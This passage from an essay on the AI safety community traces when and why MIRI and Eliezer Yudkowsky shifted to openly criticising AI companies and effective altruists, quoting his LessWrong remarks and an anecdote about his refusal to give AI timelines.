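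A participant in the 2025 LessWrong discussion thought the main difference between MIRI before and after 2022 was that it had become much less willing to play along with AI companies and effective altruists, and much more willing to criticise them openly. The change began a little earlier. By December 2021 MIRI had published Yudkowsky's view that almost everyone in the field was avoiding the hard problems, as well as his attack on Open Philanthropy's forecast. But his criticism only reached people who had not followed the technical arguments in April 2022, so it is understandable that they date the break from then.

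Yudkowsky later gave his own explanation on LessWrong, after readers complained that he was abrasive. He wrote that "being very polite about the house burning down wasn't working". He added that being less polite might not work either, but it took less time, and he was too tired to go back. This is consistent with what he had said in April 2022 about trying not to cause panic. But he wrote it some years afterwards, in answer to a complaint about his manners, and he did not explain why he chose spring 2022.

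It also doesn't explain Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year, which seems to be much older than the change in tone. Someone in the same thread recalled asking him about his timelines over lunch at a decision theory workshop in Cambridge ten years earlier, and said that he blew a raspberry and fell asleep.
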